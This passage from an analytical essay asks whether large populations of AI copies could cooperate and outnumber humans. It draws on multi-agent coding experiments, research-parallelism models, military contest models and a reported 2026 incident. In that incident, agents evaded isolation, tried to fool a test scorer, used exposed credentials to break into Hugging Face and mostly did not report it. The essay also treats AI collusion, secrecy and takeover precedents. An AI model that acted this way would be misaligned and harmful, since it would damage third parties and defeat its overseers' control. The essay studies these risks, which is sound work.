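Members of a team often duplicated each other's work. Kim and colleagues report a redundancy of 0.41 for centralised teams and 0.50 for decentralised ones, but they define redundancy in one place as the share of subtasks that several agents performed and in another as the average similarity of the agents' outputs. They also report that independent agents amplify errors 17-fold. This figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. The teams failed tasks only about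 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

The study is a limited test of the third premise because the researchers gave each team about the same total computing budget as a single agent, so every member of a larger team got less. This tested whether it helps to split a fixed budget, but in the argument from numbers, new copies come with new hardware. With three extra agents and the hardware to run them, an operator could have one agent build the wall and give the other three other work. The Minecraft results show that extra agents can waste effort on sequential work, but they don't show that having more copies makes an operator worse off.

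Teams also do better on short, self-contained problems. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which five agents together scored 89 percent on a test of small programming tasks. Voting can correct individual errors on such tasks, but in longer ones each agent acts on what it has seen so far, so a mistake can affect everything that follows.

### Large programs by many agents

Two experiments in early 2026 used larger teams on much larger jobs. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a processor can run. The copies had no leader. Each copy claimed a task by writing a short text file, so that the others would choose something else, and merged its changes into the shared code when it finished.

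At first the work divided easily. Hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, so each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. All 16 hit the same fault, fixed it in their own way and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one.

Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve the files GCC had not compiled, and the agent could narrow it down by giving more of those files to GCC. Because the selections were random, different agents found different faults and could work in parallel again. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were combined, and finding those required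 another technique.

After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three kinds of processor. Chris Lattner, who has designed several well-known compilers and programming languages, reviewed it. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

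The team also ran into the limits of the model. To start Linux on one of the three kinds of processor, the compiler had to produce startup code of at most 32 kilobytes. It produced more than 60, so the agents had it use GCC for that step. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining faults but did not fully succeed. He had also given the project to earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 could write a working compiler, but not one that could compile any large real project. A better model overcame that limit, and it is not clear that more copies of the old one would have. Carlini did not run the project with one agent or with 100, so nobody knows how much of the speed came from having 16.

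Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran hundreds of agents on one project. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the first attempts went badly. The agents were equals and claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. They held on to the file too long or forgot to release it, so 20 agents did the work of two or three. Amdahl's formula would predict that result if more than a third of the job were sequential, but most of the waiting came from how the agents worked together, not from the job itself.

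Cursor then removed the locks, which helped, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor next gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, each worker completed one task and ignored the rest, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could now change the same program with few conflicts. Cursor also added an agent to check and combine the workers' changes, but removed it because the workers had to wait for it.

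In nearly a week, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The number of lines is a poor measure of useful work, since a better team might have needed fewer. Lin doesn't report how much more the hundreds of agents achieved than 20 would have under the same arrangement. But the experiment shows that good organisation can keep far more agents busy than the first attempts suggested.

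*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents more systematically, in teams developing web applications. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose in larger teams. Total token use kept rising too. The paper attributes the rise to the work of coordination. A company in a hurry might accept higher token use per agent if a larger team finished sooner. Still, together with Cursor's experience, these figures suggest that the best team size depends on both the task and how the agents work together.

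### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Research matters more to the argument from numbers than any other kind of work, because it could lead to more copies. In economists' model of the research loop, the speed of progress depends on the amount of research labour, *E*, raised to a power λ. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that λ is normally at most 1. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because researchers duplicate work and have trouble coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast.

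Progress in this model can become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this within ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

He therefore adds a limit on how much research labour can be useful at one time. In simplified form,

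*E* = min(*L*, *P*)

where *L* is the research labour available and *P* is the most that current methods can divide up, coordinate and combine. He calls the methods that raise *P* "parallelization technology". Cursor's planners and Carlini's new test are small examples. When *L* is greater than *P*, extra researchers add nothing until someone finds a way to raise *P*.

Suppose a company has 5,000 human researchers, λ is 0.5, and current methods could use at most 50,000 researchers. It then starts running 20 million AI researchers, the central estimate of Chan and colleagues. Under the standard model, progress becomes 63 times as fast. With Trammell's limit, it becomes only about three times as fast. The figure of 50,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

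Two things keep *P* finite. First, some experiments, such as long training runs, consist of steps that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but don't finish any of them sooner. Second, the researchers have to share results, avoid repeating each other's work and divide the promising ideas among themselves. They can't avoid these limits by testing every possible model at once. Even if each weight in a model of 10 trillion weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

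Whether the research loop accelerates depends on how fast *P* grows. If it grows at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it grows more slowly, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate. Trammell does not say which case is most likely. He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up when the number of researchers grew slowly, but it may not keep up when the number multiplies within months.

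The standard models have considerable evidence behind them, but it comes from that slower period. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses such evidence to argue that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues note that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers. That is a good reason to think that today's thousands of researchers are not too many, but much weaker evidence that the twenty-millionth would have anything useful to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests one reason to doubt it: a growing population of AI researchers might take on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving newcomers with tasks that are harder and harder to divide.

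### Better organisation and faster copies

One reply to Trammell is that AI researchers will be much easier to organise than people. A new copy can start with everything another copy has read, without years of training. Copies can exchange code and records of experiments directly. Trammell accepts that switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large jump in *P*, but a single jump may not be enough if the number of researchers keeps growing. He adds that copies, unlike human researchers, will presumably not leave to found competing companies.

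Another reply is that the operator can run the copies faster instead of running more of them. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary research company with fewer staff and much less time than today's companies, but the same total computing power. A reader who expects this company to achieve much less should also expect a company with many very fast AI researchers to achieve much more. This is a good argument that thinking time matters, but it is less helpful where experiments are slow, because it keeps the total computing power for them fixed and does not show how much faster they could run.

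Ord also points out that progress can approach infinite speed within a finite time only if the length of each research round, from one AI system to a better one, shrinks rapidly towards zero. More copies might make each new system a bigger improvement, but if every round includes a three-month training run, there can be no more than four rounds a year.

The copies may also improve in quality. A copy that is better at choosing which experiments to run may need far fewer of them, so AI research could progress faster without more copies. This would not support the third premise, because the extra progress would come from better judgement.

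Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This could settle part of the question by showing when new agents begin to duplicate old work and how far better tools delay that point. The experiments by Google, Carlini and Cursor come close in different ways, but none increased the number of agents into the thousands while keeping everything else the same.

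### Which work scales with numbers

Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it can perform, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Bottlenecks vary greatly between kinds of work, so the gain from more copies does too.

| Kind of work | Examples | Effect of many more copies |
|---|---|---|
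| Separate jobs | Answering customers, translating documents | Output rises almost in proportion |
| Search with a reliable check | Looking for security flaws, proving theorems | Success becomes more likely, up to the limit of the model's ability |
| Large projects with many parts | Writing a compiler or a browser | Large gains with good organisation, small ones without it |
| Judgements that nobody can check | Choosing a strategy, forecasting a war | Small gains, because the copies share their errors |
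| Long chains of dependent steps | Testing a drug, training a large model | Almost no gain in speed |

The third premise holds for the first row and fails, to different degrees, for the others. The work each copy does (*w*) often falls as the number of copies (*N*) rises. When Cursor's 20 agents did the work of two or three, *w* was between a tenth and a seventh of what a single agent could do.

But people have most of the same problems. Billions of human workers can't all help to write one browser either, so a fair comparison has to discount the numbers on both sides. Copies now share information faster than people do, but they are also more likely to share each other's blind spots. A population of copies as large as the human workforce might therefore easily beat it at finding flaws in millions of programs, but do worse at deciding what to do with them.

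## Whether copies act as one side

Karnofsky stipulates the fourth premise of the argument from numbers, that the copies all work towards the same end. Identical weights do not guarantee this, though they can make it seem obvious.

To act as one side, copies need a shared goal, some communication and a willingness to act together. They share a goal if the same outcome would satisfy all of them. They can communicate if one copy's output can reach another's context. They are willing to act together if each will do its part even when that hurts its own task. Copies that run from the same file also have identical weights, but a united side doesn't need these, since soldiers in human armies act together even though their brains differ.

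### Rivals, specialists and successors

Suppose two companies use copies of the same model to negotiate over a shipment of steel. The buyer's copy has instructions to get the lowest price, and the seller's copy has instructions to get the highest. The copies have identical weights and exchange messages, but if each follows its instructions, they are opponents, because every dollar one company gains comes from the other. They are on one side only if they share a goal that overrides their instructions. A researcher could look for such a goal by comparing their deals with those that two unrelated models reach. If copies of one model reveal their customers' limits to each other more often than unrelated models do, they may be colluding.

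Copies with the same employer can also come to differ. One that has spent a week on a company's accounts has read things no other copy has, and may reach different conclusions about what to do next. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, makes copies differ more because it changes their weights. Copies fine-tuned to write programs could still work well with copies fine-tuned to find bugs, but fine-tuning can also change what a model tries to achieve.

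A successor model may be a rival to its predecessor, since it has different weights and takes over the predecessor's machines. If the old model had a goal of its own, an upgrade could defeat that goal as thoroughly as a human opponent could. The old model might try to pass the goal on. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems with harmful aims could "poison" the development of their successors if they do the research. If old models failed to pass on their goals, the AI side would lose members every time a company released a better model.

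### Why copies might cooperate more easily than people

One reason to expect copies to act together is Bostrom's argument that duplicates would have well-aligned goals. Another is that copies can predict each other. A copy considering a joint plan can judge whether the others will keep their word by asking itself what it would do in their place, whereas people have to guess.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how even selfish copies could end up cooperating. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. A selfish player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if a copy believes that another copy will make the same choice with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* points if it cooperates and *q* + 5(1 −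 *q*) if it doesn't. Cooperation then looks better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because neither choice causes the other, but copies that reasoned this way would cooperate even if it isn't.

A copy that stops may also lose less than a soldier who dies. Its weights remain and other copies usually keep running, so a copy that cares about an outcome in the world, and not about its own run, can sacrifice itself and lose little.

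### Why they might not

Much of what a current model tries to do comes from the instructions in its context, and different customers write different instructions. Amodei also disputes the assumption that a model must have one coherent goal. He writes that models learn a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from text, and that later training mostly selects among them. Models can show different personalities in different circumstances. A million copies working in different contexts might therefore want quite different things.

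Copies also lack a communication channel they can trust. A copy invited to join a conspiracy can't easily tell whether the invitation comes from a conspirator or an investigator. Having the same weights makes this harder, because an investigator can run the same model, tell it to play a conspirator, and get messages in exactly the right style.

A secret plan also needs everyone to keep quiet. If each of *N* copies has an independent chance *t* of telling a person about it, the chance that nobody does is

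(1 − *t*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each of 1,200 copies independently has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the plan, it stays secret about 30 percent of the time. With a million copies, it almost never does. A very large conspiracy can stay secret only if that chance is tiny or the copies' choices are strongly correlated, so that if one keeps quiet, nearly all do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

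In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another organised themselves and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is based on about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents sent each other. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

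The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and closed environment, and switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of them.

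Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages in a software store that all the environments used, and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer. The next morning, an agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that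 could be traced to the newcomer.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next day it got data out of the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By that afternoon, about 60 percent of the board's traffic was about the attack. About 700 agents took part, gaining control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloading four private collections of code.

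Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. A week later, OpenAI found evidence linking its own agents to the attack.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to label the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. These agents all joined during the hour with the most new arrivals, and each could have several reasons.

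| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

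OpenAI's report describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. In their analysis, this was the primary motive of about 60 percent of the agents, and looking for solutions or records of other attempts was the primary motive of about 30 percent. They did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt might also show how the scorer worked.

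On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits the transcripts, but many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it".

Only 21 of the 100 mentioned helping others as a reason to attack Hugging Face, but there is other evidence that they were willing to help. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the results. Coordinators recruited volunteers who had little computing budget left, and sometimes pressured them heavily.

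These sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many of the volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen their flag. One with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it decided the risk to its task was too high.

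### Who stayed out

OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, and most never used the message board. If that phrase means at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent used it. The most likely explanation is that most had no reason to look for help or never found the board. OpenAI reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. A task from that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board.

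About 500 agents used the board but did not join the attack. Many had probably stopped running before it began or arrived as it was ending. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. At most about 50 agents therefore had a clear opportunity to join but did not.

One of these agents wrote in its reasoning that it should avoid the activity, which it called malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not count how many others had similar objections, preferred another project or ran out of budget. Other agents objected only to particular actions. One kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Agents running the same model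 could therefore make different decisions about the same attack.

### How far the incident supports the premise

The incident shows that hundreds of agents can form a working group within days, without any person telling them to. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Nobody knows how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

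None of the 1,200 agents alerted a person or reported the activity outside the group, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so. If the agents had chosen independently, their silence would suggest that each had less than about a 0.25 percent chance of telling anyone. But some saw no way to reach a person, so the same model might behave differently if it had an easy way to report wrongdoing.

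The agents in the attack did not need identical weights to act together. About 95 percent used an internal research model, and about 5 percent used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. When agents looked for their "exact duplicates", they meant agents with the same task. However, agents often understood very terse messages at once, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were similar models working on similar tasks.

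Similar agents also came up with the same ideas separately. Some had started another message board five hours before the main one, and two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. After OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July, new ones appeared within two days. But the research model's training had encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI had trained it to work with other agents through an official tool, and later found that it had sometimes used improvised channels during training and gained from doing so. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about models without such training, though Wijk and colleagues note reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards.

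The agents also had trouble trusting and organising each other. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead. Another asked everyone to wait, but someone then overwrote its work. A third accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Nineteen agents had begun to sign messages by the end of 13 July so that others could verify who had sent them, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

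The agents had little reason to oppose each other, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Their tasks differed, but one agent's success did not make another fail, and a trick that fooled the scorer would have helped them all. Copies working for rival customers lack this common interest. The incident therefore shows that agents can unite when their goals are compatible, but leaves open whether copies with opposed instructions would.

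A later experiment suggests that a model with the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions and software. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product. In a large population, however, that could still leave many attackers. If 10 percent of a million agents would attack under the original conditions, up to 1,000 might still do so under the new ones.

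The investigation also raised the question of whether models favour each other when one judges another. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. A second reviewer running the same model wrote that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. This could be favouritism or a habit of accepting the claims in any text it reads. To tell which, researchers would need to give the same reviewer similar transcripts from people and from unrelated models.

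In the same incident, on 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the software store, and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had made no agreement with them. A new model can therefore use what its predecessor gained without sharing its goals, and could even use it against the predecessor.

### The same weakness in every copy

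After reading the research paper on ExploitGym, the agents wrongly concluded that a model would check their transcripts when scoring them. OpenAI had not set up that check, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it had obtained within hours. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check.

The mistake spread through the board, where newcomers read that the check was strict. The group corrected some other errors quickly. One agent predicted that many environments would soon restart, and others rejected the theory when the restart didn't come. The agents had no such evidence about the scorer, because each agent's run normally ended when it submitted its answer. Copies can therefore share a false belief for a long time if nothing in their ordinary work contradicts it.

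An opponent could exploit copies' tendency to react alike. Suppose a misleading message has a 1 percent chance of fooling any given person, independently of everyone else. If it is sent to 1,000 people, it fools about ten. If it is sent to 1,000 copies that all react alike, it has a 1 percent chance of fooling all of them and otherwise fools none. The average is ten in both cases, but an opponent with access to the model can test hundreds of messages in private and send only one that works. Real copies have different contexts and respond partly at random, so few messages would fool all of them, but a message could still fool far more copies than people.

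Measures that people take against a model can also affect all its copies at once. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known work of the research model's whole family and locked away the weights, but it found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. Human soldiers share no part that an enemy could remove from all of them at once. But this method works only on copies that people can find and control.

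A population could protect itself by including many different models, so that no single flaw affected all of them. But it would then lose some of the similarity that makes copies predictable to each other. The Hugging Face agents show that two different models can work together, but both came from the same company and were taking the same test.

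## What numbers decide in different kinds of contest

A large, united population of copies still has to beat an opponent. The fifth premise of the argument from numbers is that the larger side wins, which is true only in some contests.

In a contest, two sides want outcomes that can't both happen, and each side's actions affect which one does. A side dominates a contest if it wins almost every time, even when its opponent plays as well as possible. Numbers dominate a contest if a side can always come to dominate it by adding enough copies, each as skilled as the opponent. The strong claim, that the larger side wins any contest, can be true only if numbers dominate every contest.

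### Games that numbers cannot win

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has nine squares, so a game can go in at most 362,880 ways. A computer can check them all almost instantly and confirm that either player can always avoid losing, using a method a child can learn. A million copies of an AI system could debate each move for a year and still not beat a child who had learned it, because they could place only one mark per turn and the child would always have a safe reply.

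A draw is enough to refute the strong claim, but in some games the larger side loses. In one such game, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of three, and whoever takes the last match wins. The second player can always win by taking all the matches left after the first player's move, so a million copies that have to move first will lose to one person who knows this.

Real copies might bribe the child or steal the matches, but they would then be winning a contest of bribery or theft, and whether numbers win those is a separate question. Extra copies don't help in these games because one player can already find the best move, and the best move isn't good enough to win. In wars and elections, nobody knows the best move, so extra effort may find a better one.

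### How much extra effort is worth

Economists describe such contests with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning. A common one is

*p* = *x*<sup>*m*</sup> ÷ (*x*<sup>*m*</sup> + *y*<sup>*m*</sup>)

Here *p* is one side's chance of winning, *x* is its effort and *y* is its opponent's effort. The exponent *m* measures how much effort matters.

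| *m* | Chance of winning with 10 times the opponent's effort | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 97% |
| 1 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 99% | over 99.99% |

A race to find something hidden has an *m* of 1. Suppose two sides are looking for the same flaw in a program, and every attempt is equally likely to find it. If one side makes ten times as many attempts as the other, it makes ten of every eleven, so it finds the flaw first 91 percent of the time. Its chance is lower if it has ten times as many copies but they duplicate each other's work, because they then add up to less than ten times the effort.

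The formula can mislead because it assumes that numbers dominate. As long as *m* is above zero, a side's chance of winning approaches 100 percent as that side grows. The formula also depends only on the ratio between the sides, so it gives ten copies against one the same chance as ten million against one million, which is wrong in many real contests.

### Lanchester's laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of battle during the First World War. Let *x* and *y* now be the numbers of fighters on each side, and let α and β be the quality of each side's fighters, meaning how fast one fighter can destroy enemies.

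In the first model, everyone can aim at any enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

d*x*/d*t* = −β*y* and d*y*/d*t* = −α*x*

It follows that α*x*² − β*y*² stays the same throughout the battle. The side with the larger product of quality and squared numbers therefore still has fighters left when the other side has none, which is called the square law. If 300 fighters meet 100, each of the 100 has to be nine times as effective to make the fight even. The larger side fires three times as many shots at a third as many targets, so each fighter on the smaller side faces nine times as much fire. If the fighters are equally good, the larger side wins with about 283 survivors.

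The square law assumes that all fighters can reach the enemy from the start and switch to a new target as soon as one falls. It leaves out retreat, surrender and reinforcements.

If the same armies meet on a narrow bridge, where they can only fight one against one, most of the 300 must wait. The linear law then applies, and the side with the larger product of quality multiplied by numbers wins. Three times the numbers now offset only three times the quality, and if the fighters are equally good, the larger side ends with 200 survivors. The linear law also describes two armies firing blindly into areas of fixed size, because a larger army has more targets in its area and so takes more hits.

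Numbers therefore matter much more when a whole side can act at once. Both models leave out chance, so the larger side always wins if quality is equal, whereas real wars are less predictable.

### Numbers in real wars

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle found that the usual measures of material strength, such as the size of each side's economy or armed forces, predicted the winners of modern wars little better than a coin toss. He thinks how armies use their forces matters more. Soldiers who spread out, use cover and advance while others pin the enemy down with fire can survive firepower that would destroy a less skilful army. One of his cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when British forces attacked German lines in Normandy with far more tanks and control of the air. The German defences were deep and well hidden, and the British gained only a few miles.

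Biddle's findings are good evidence against predicting the winner of a war from a head count, but they do not show that numbers are useless. A government that expects to be crushed will often give in without fighting, so the wars that are fought are disproportionately ones that either side might have won. Biddle's main explanation is also a difference in skill, while the argument from numbers assumes that the two sides are equally skilled. His findings are a bigger problem for that argument when the copies have read a great deal about war but never fought one, because they may be less skilled than their opponents.

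Small forces have sometimes beaten empires. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) discusses three examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that somewhat better technology and experience, together with cunning diplomacy, can let a small group take over a large region. If so, AI systems might not need overwhelming superiority to do the same.

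These examples are open to several objections. Tens of thousands of local allies joined Cortés in besieging the Aztec capital, so his army was not really small. Smallpox had already killed many of the city's defenders, including an emperor. The Incas had just fought a civil war. The examples are also famous because the invaders won, and failed expeditions get less attention. Cortés himself nearly failed in 1520, when the Aztecs drove his men out of the capital and killed hundreds of them.

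The Spaniards' allies matter most for the argument from numbers. The Spaniards were few, but they won partly by persuading much larger groups to fight on their side. A few AI systems with many human supporters might therefore be more dangerous than a huge population of copies that everyone fears.

### When both sides grow

If two sides both multiply their copies of AI systems, the ratio between them may stay the same, but the balance between attack and defence can still shift. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* In their models, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. A common definition of the balance suggests instead that proportional growth would make no difference. Under that definition, if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, it should need $6 million to overcome defences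 that cost $2 million.

One model is about zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has *F* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds *D* and fixes them. The fraction the defender misses is (*F* − *D*) ÷ *F*, so on average the attacker is left with

*A* × (*F* − *D*) ÷ *F*

usable flaws, as long as neither side has run out of flaws to find. With ten flaws in total, if each side finds one, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

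The other model is about a ground invasion. An attacker can strike at ten points along a border, each with room for at most 10,000 soldiers from each side. The attacker needs twice as many soldiers as the defender to break through at a point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its army evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. If each side has 20,000 soldiers, the attacker sends 10,000 to each of two points and meets 2,000 defenders at each. It loses two soldiers for each defender, so 6,000 break through at each point, or 12,000 in all.

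| Size of each side | Usable flaws, if one unit of effort finds one flaw | Soldiers who break through, if one unit is 10,000 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides' forces are small, the defender leaves gaps, and growth on both sides helps the attacker exploit them until the forces are large enough for the defender to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Normandy landings. The Allies deceived the Germans into spreading their forces over many possible landing sites, and the Allied landing force was large enough to cause congestion on one beach. With far more soldiers on both sides, the Germans could have defended every site they thought likely, while the Allies would have had no room to land many more. Garfinkel and Dafoe also cite a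 much more detailed 1991 model of invasions by Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, which also predicts that the attacker's advantage rises and then falls as both forces grow.

In these models, increasing only the attacker's numbers doesn't always help, even when both sides are equally skilled. If the defender has 20,000 soldiers and the attacker goes from 20,000 to 100,000, the number who break through rises from 12,000 to 60,000. But if the defender has 50,000, no attacker gets through, however large, because only 10,000 attackers can fight at each point and they need to outnumber the 5,000 defenders there by more than two to one. Similarly, once the defender has fixed all ten flaws, a million more copies will find nothing to exploit.

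These limits depend on the models' assumptions. The invasion happens in a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding more rounds usually wouldn't change the pattern, but they have not studied this closely. An attacker that could replace its losses indefinitely might keep attacking until the defenders were exhausted. In the software model, developers add no new flaws, but real programs change all the time, so a defender has to find flaws faster than its own programmers create them.

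The defender also benefits when both sides find the same flaws, as they may tend to do if they run copies of the same model. In the extreme case where both find flaws in exactly the same order, a defender that matches the attacker's effort, at any level of effort, would leave it no flaws to exploit. The errors that copies share would then protect the defender, because the attacker would miss any flaw the defender had missed.

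In some contests, growing numbers may never come to favour defence. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship, the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles, or 2.5, get through. With 100 times as many missiles and interceptors, 250 get through. The ship could in theory surround itself with a wall of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth in missile numbers to favour attack at every scale. They are less sure about drones. Because drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, a large enough defensive swarm might fill the air around the target it protects.

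All this applies when technology gives both sides more of what they already have. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast this with the arrival of a new kind of weapon, whose effects are much harder to predict because both sides have to invent tactics for it. AI will probably bring both kinds of change.

### What happened when AI began finding flaws

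In April 2026, Anthropic gave a dozen large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding software flaws than anything on public sale. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares what happened to their software with what happened to that of Chinese firms, which could not use the model.

The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. At the average firm, the number credited to its own security team rose from about four a month to 32. The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure had been 1.4 percent before the launch, and it fell by about two thirds. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 percent.

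These results fit the part of the software model in which more effort by the defender leaves less for the attacker. The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell, but that doesn't mean there were fewer attacks. In a comparison with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change, and if disclosures double while that number stays the same, the share halves. So the clearest finding is that publishing many more flaws did not lead to more attacks in the first months. It will take longer to see whether defenders also found flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.

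The case can't show what happens when both sides grow, because attackers did not have the model. Both the quality and the number of searchers changed, so nobody can tell how much running more copies of an older model would have achieved.

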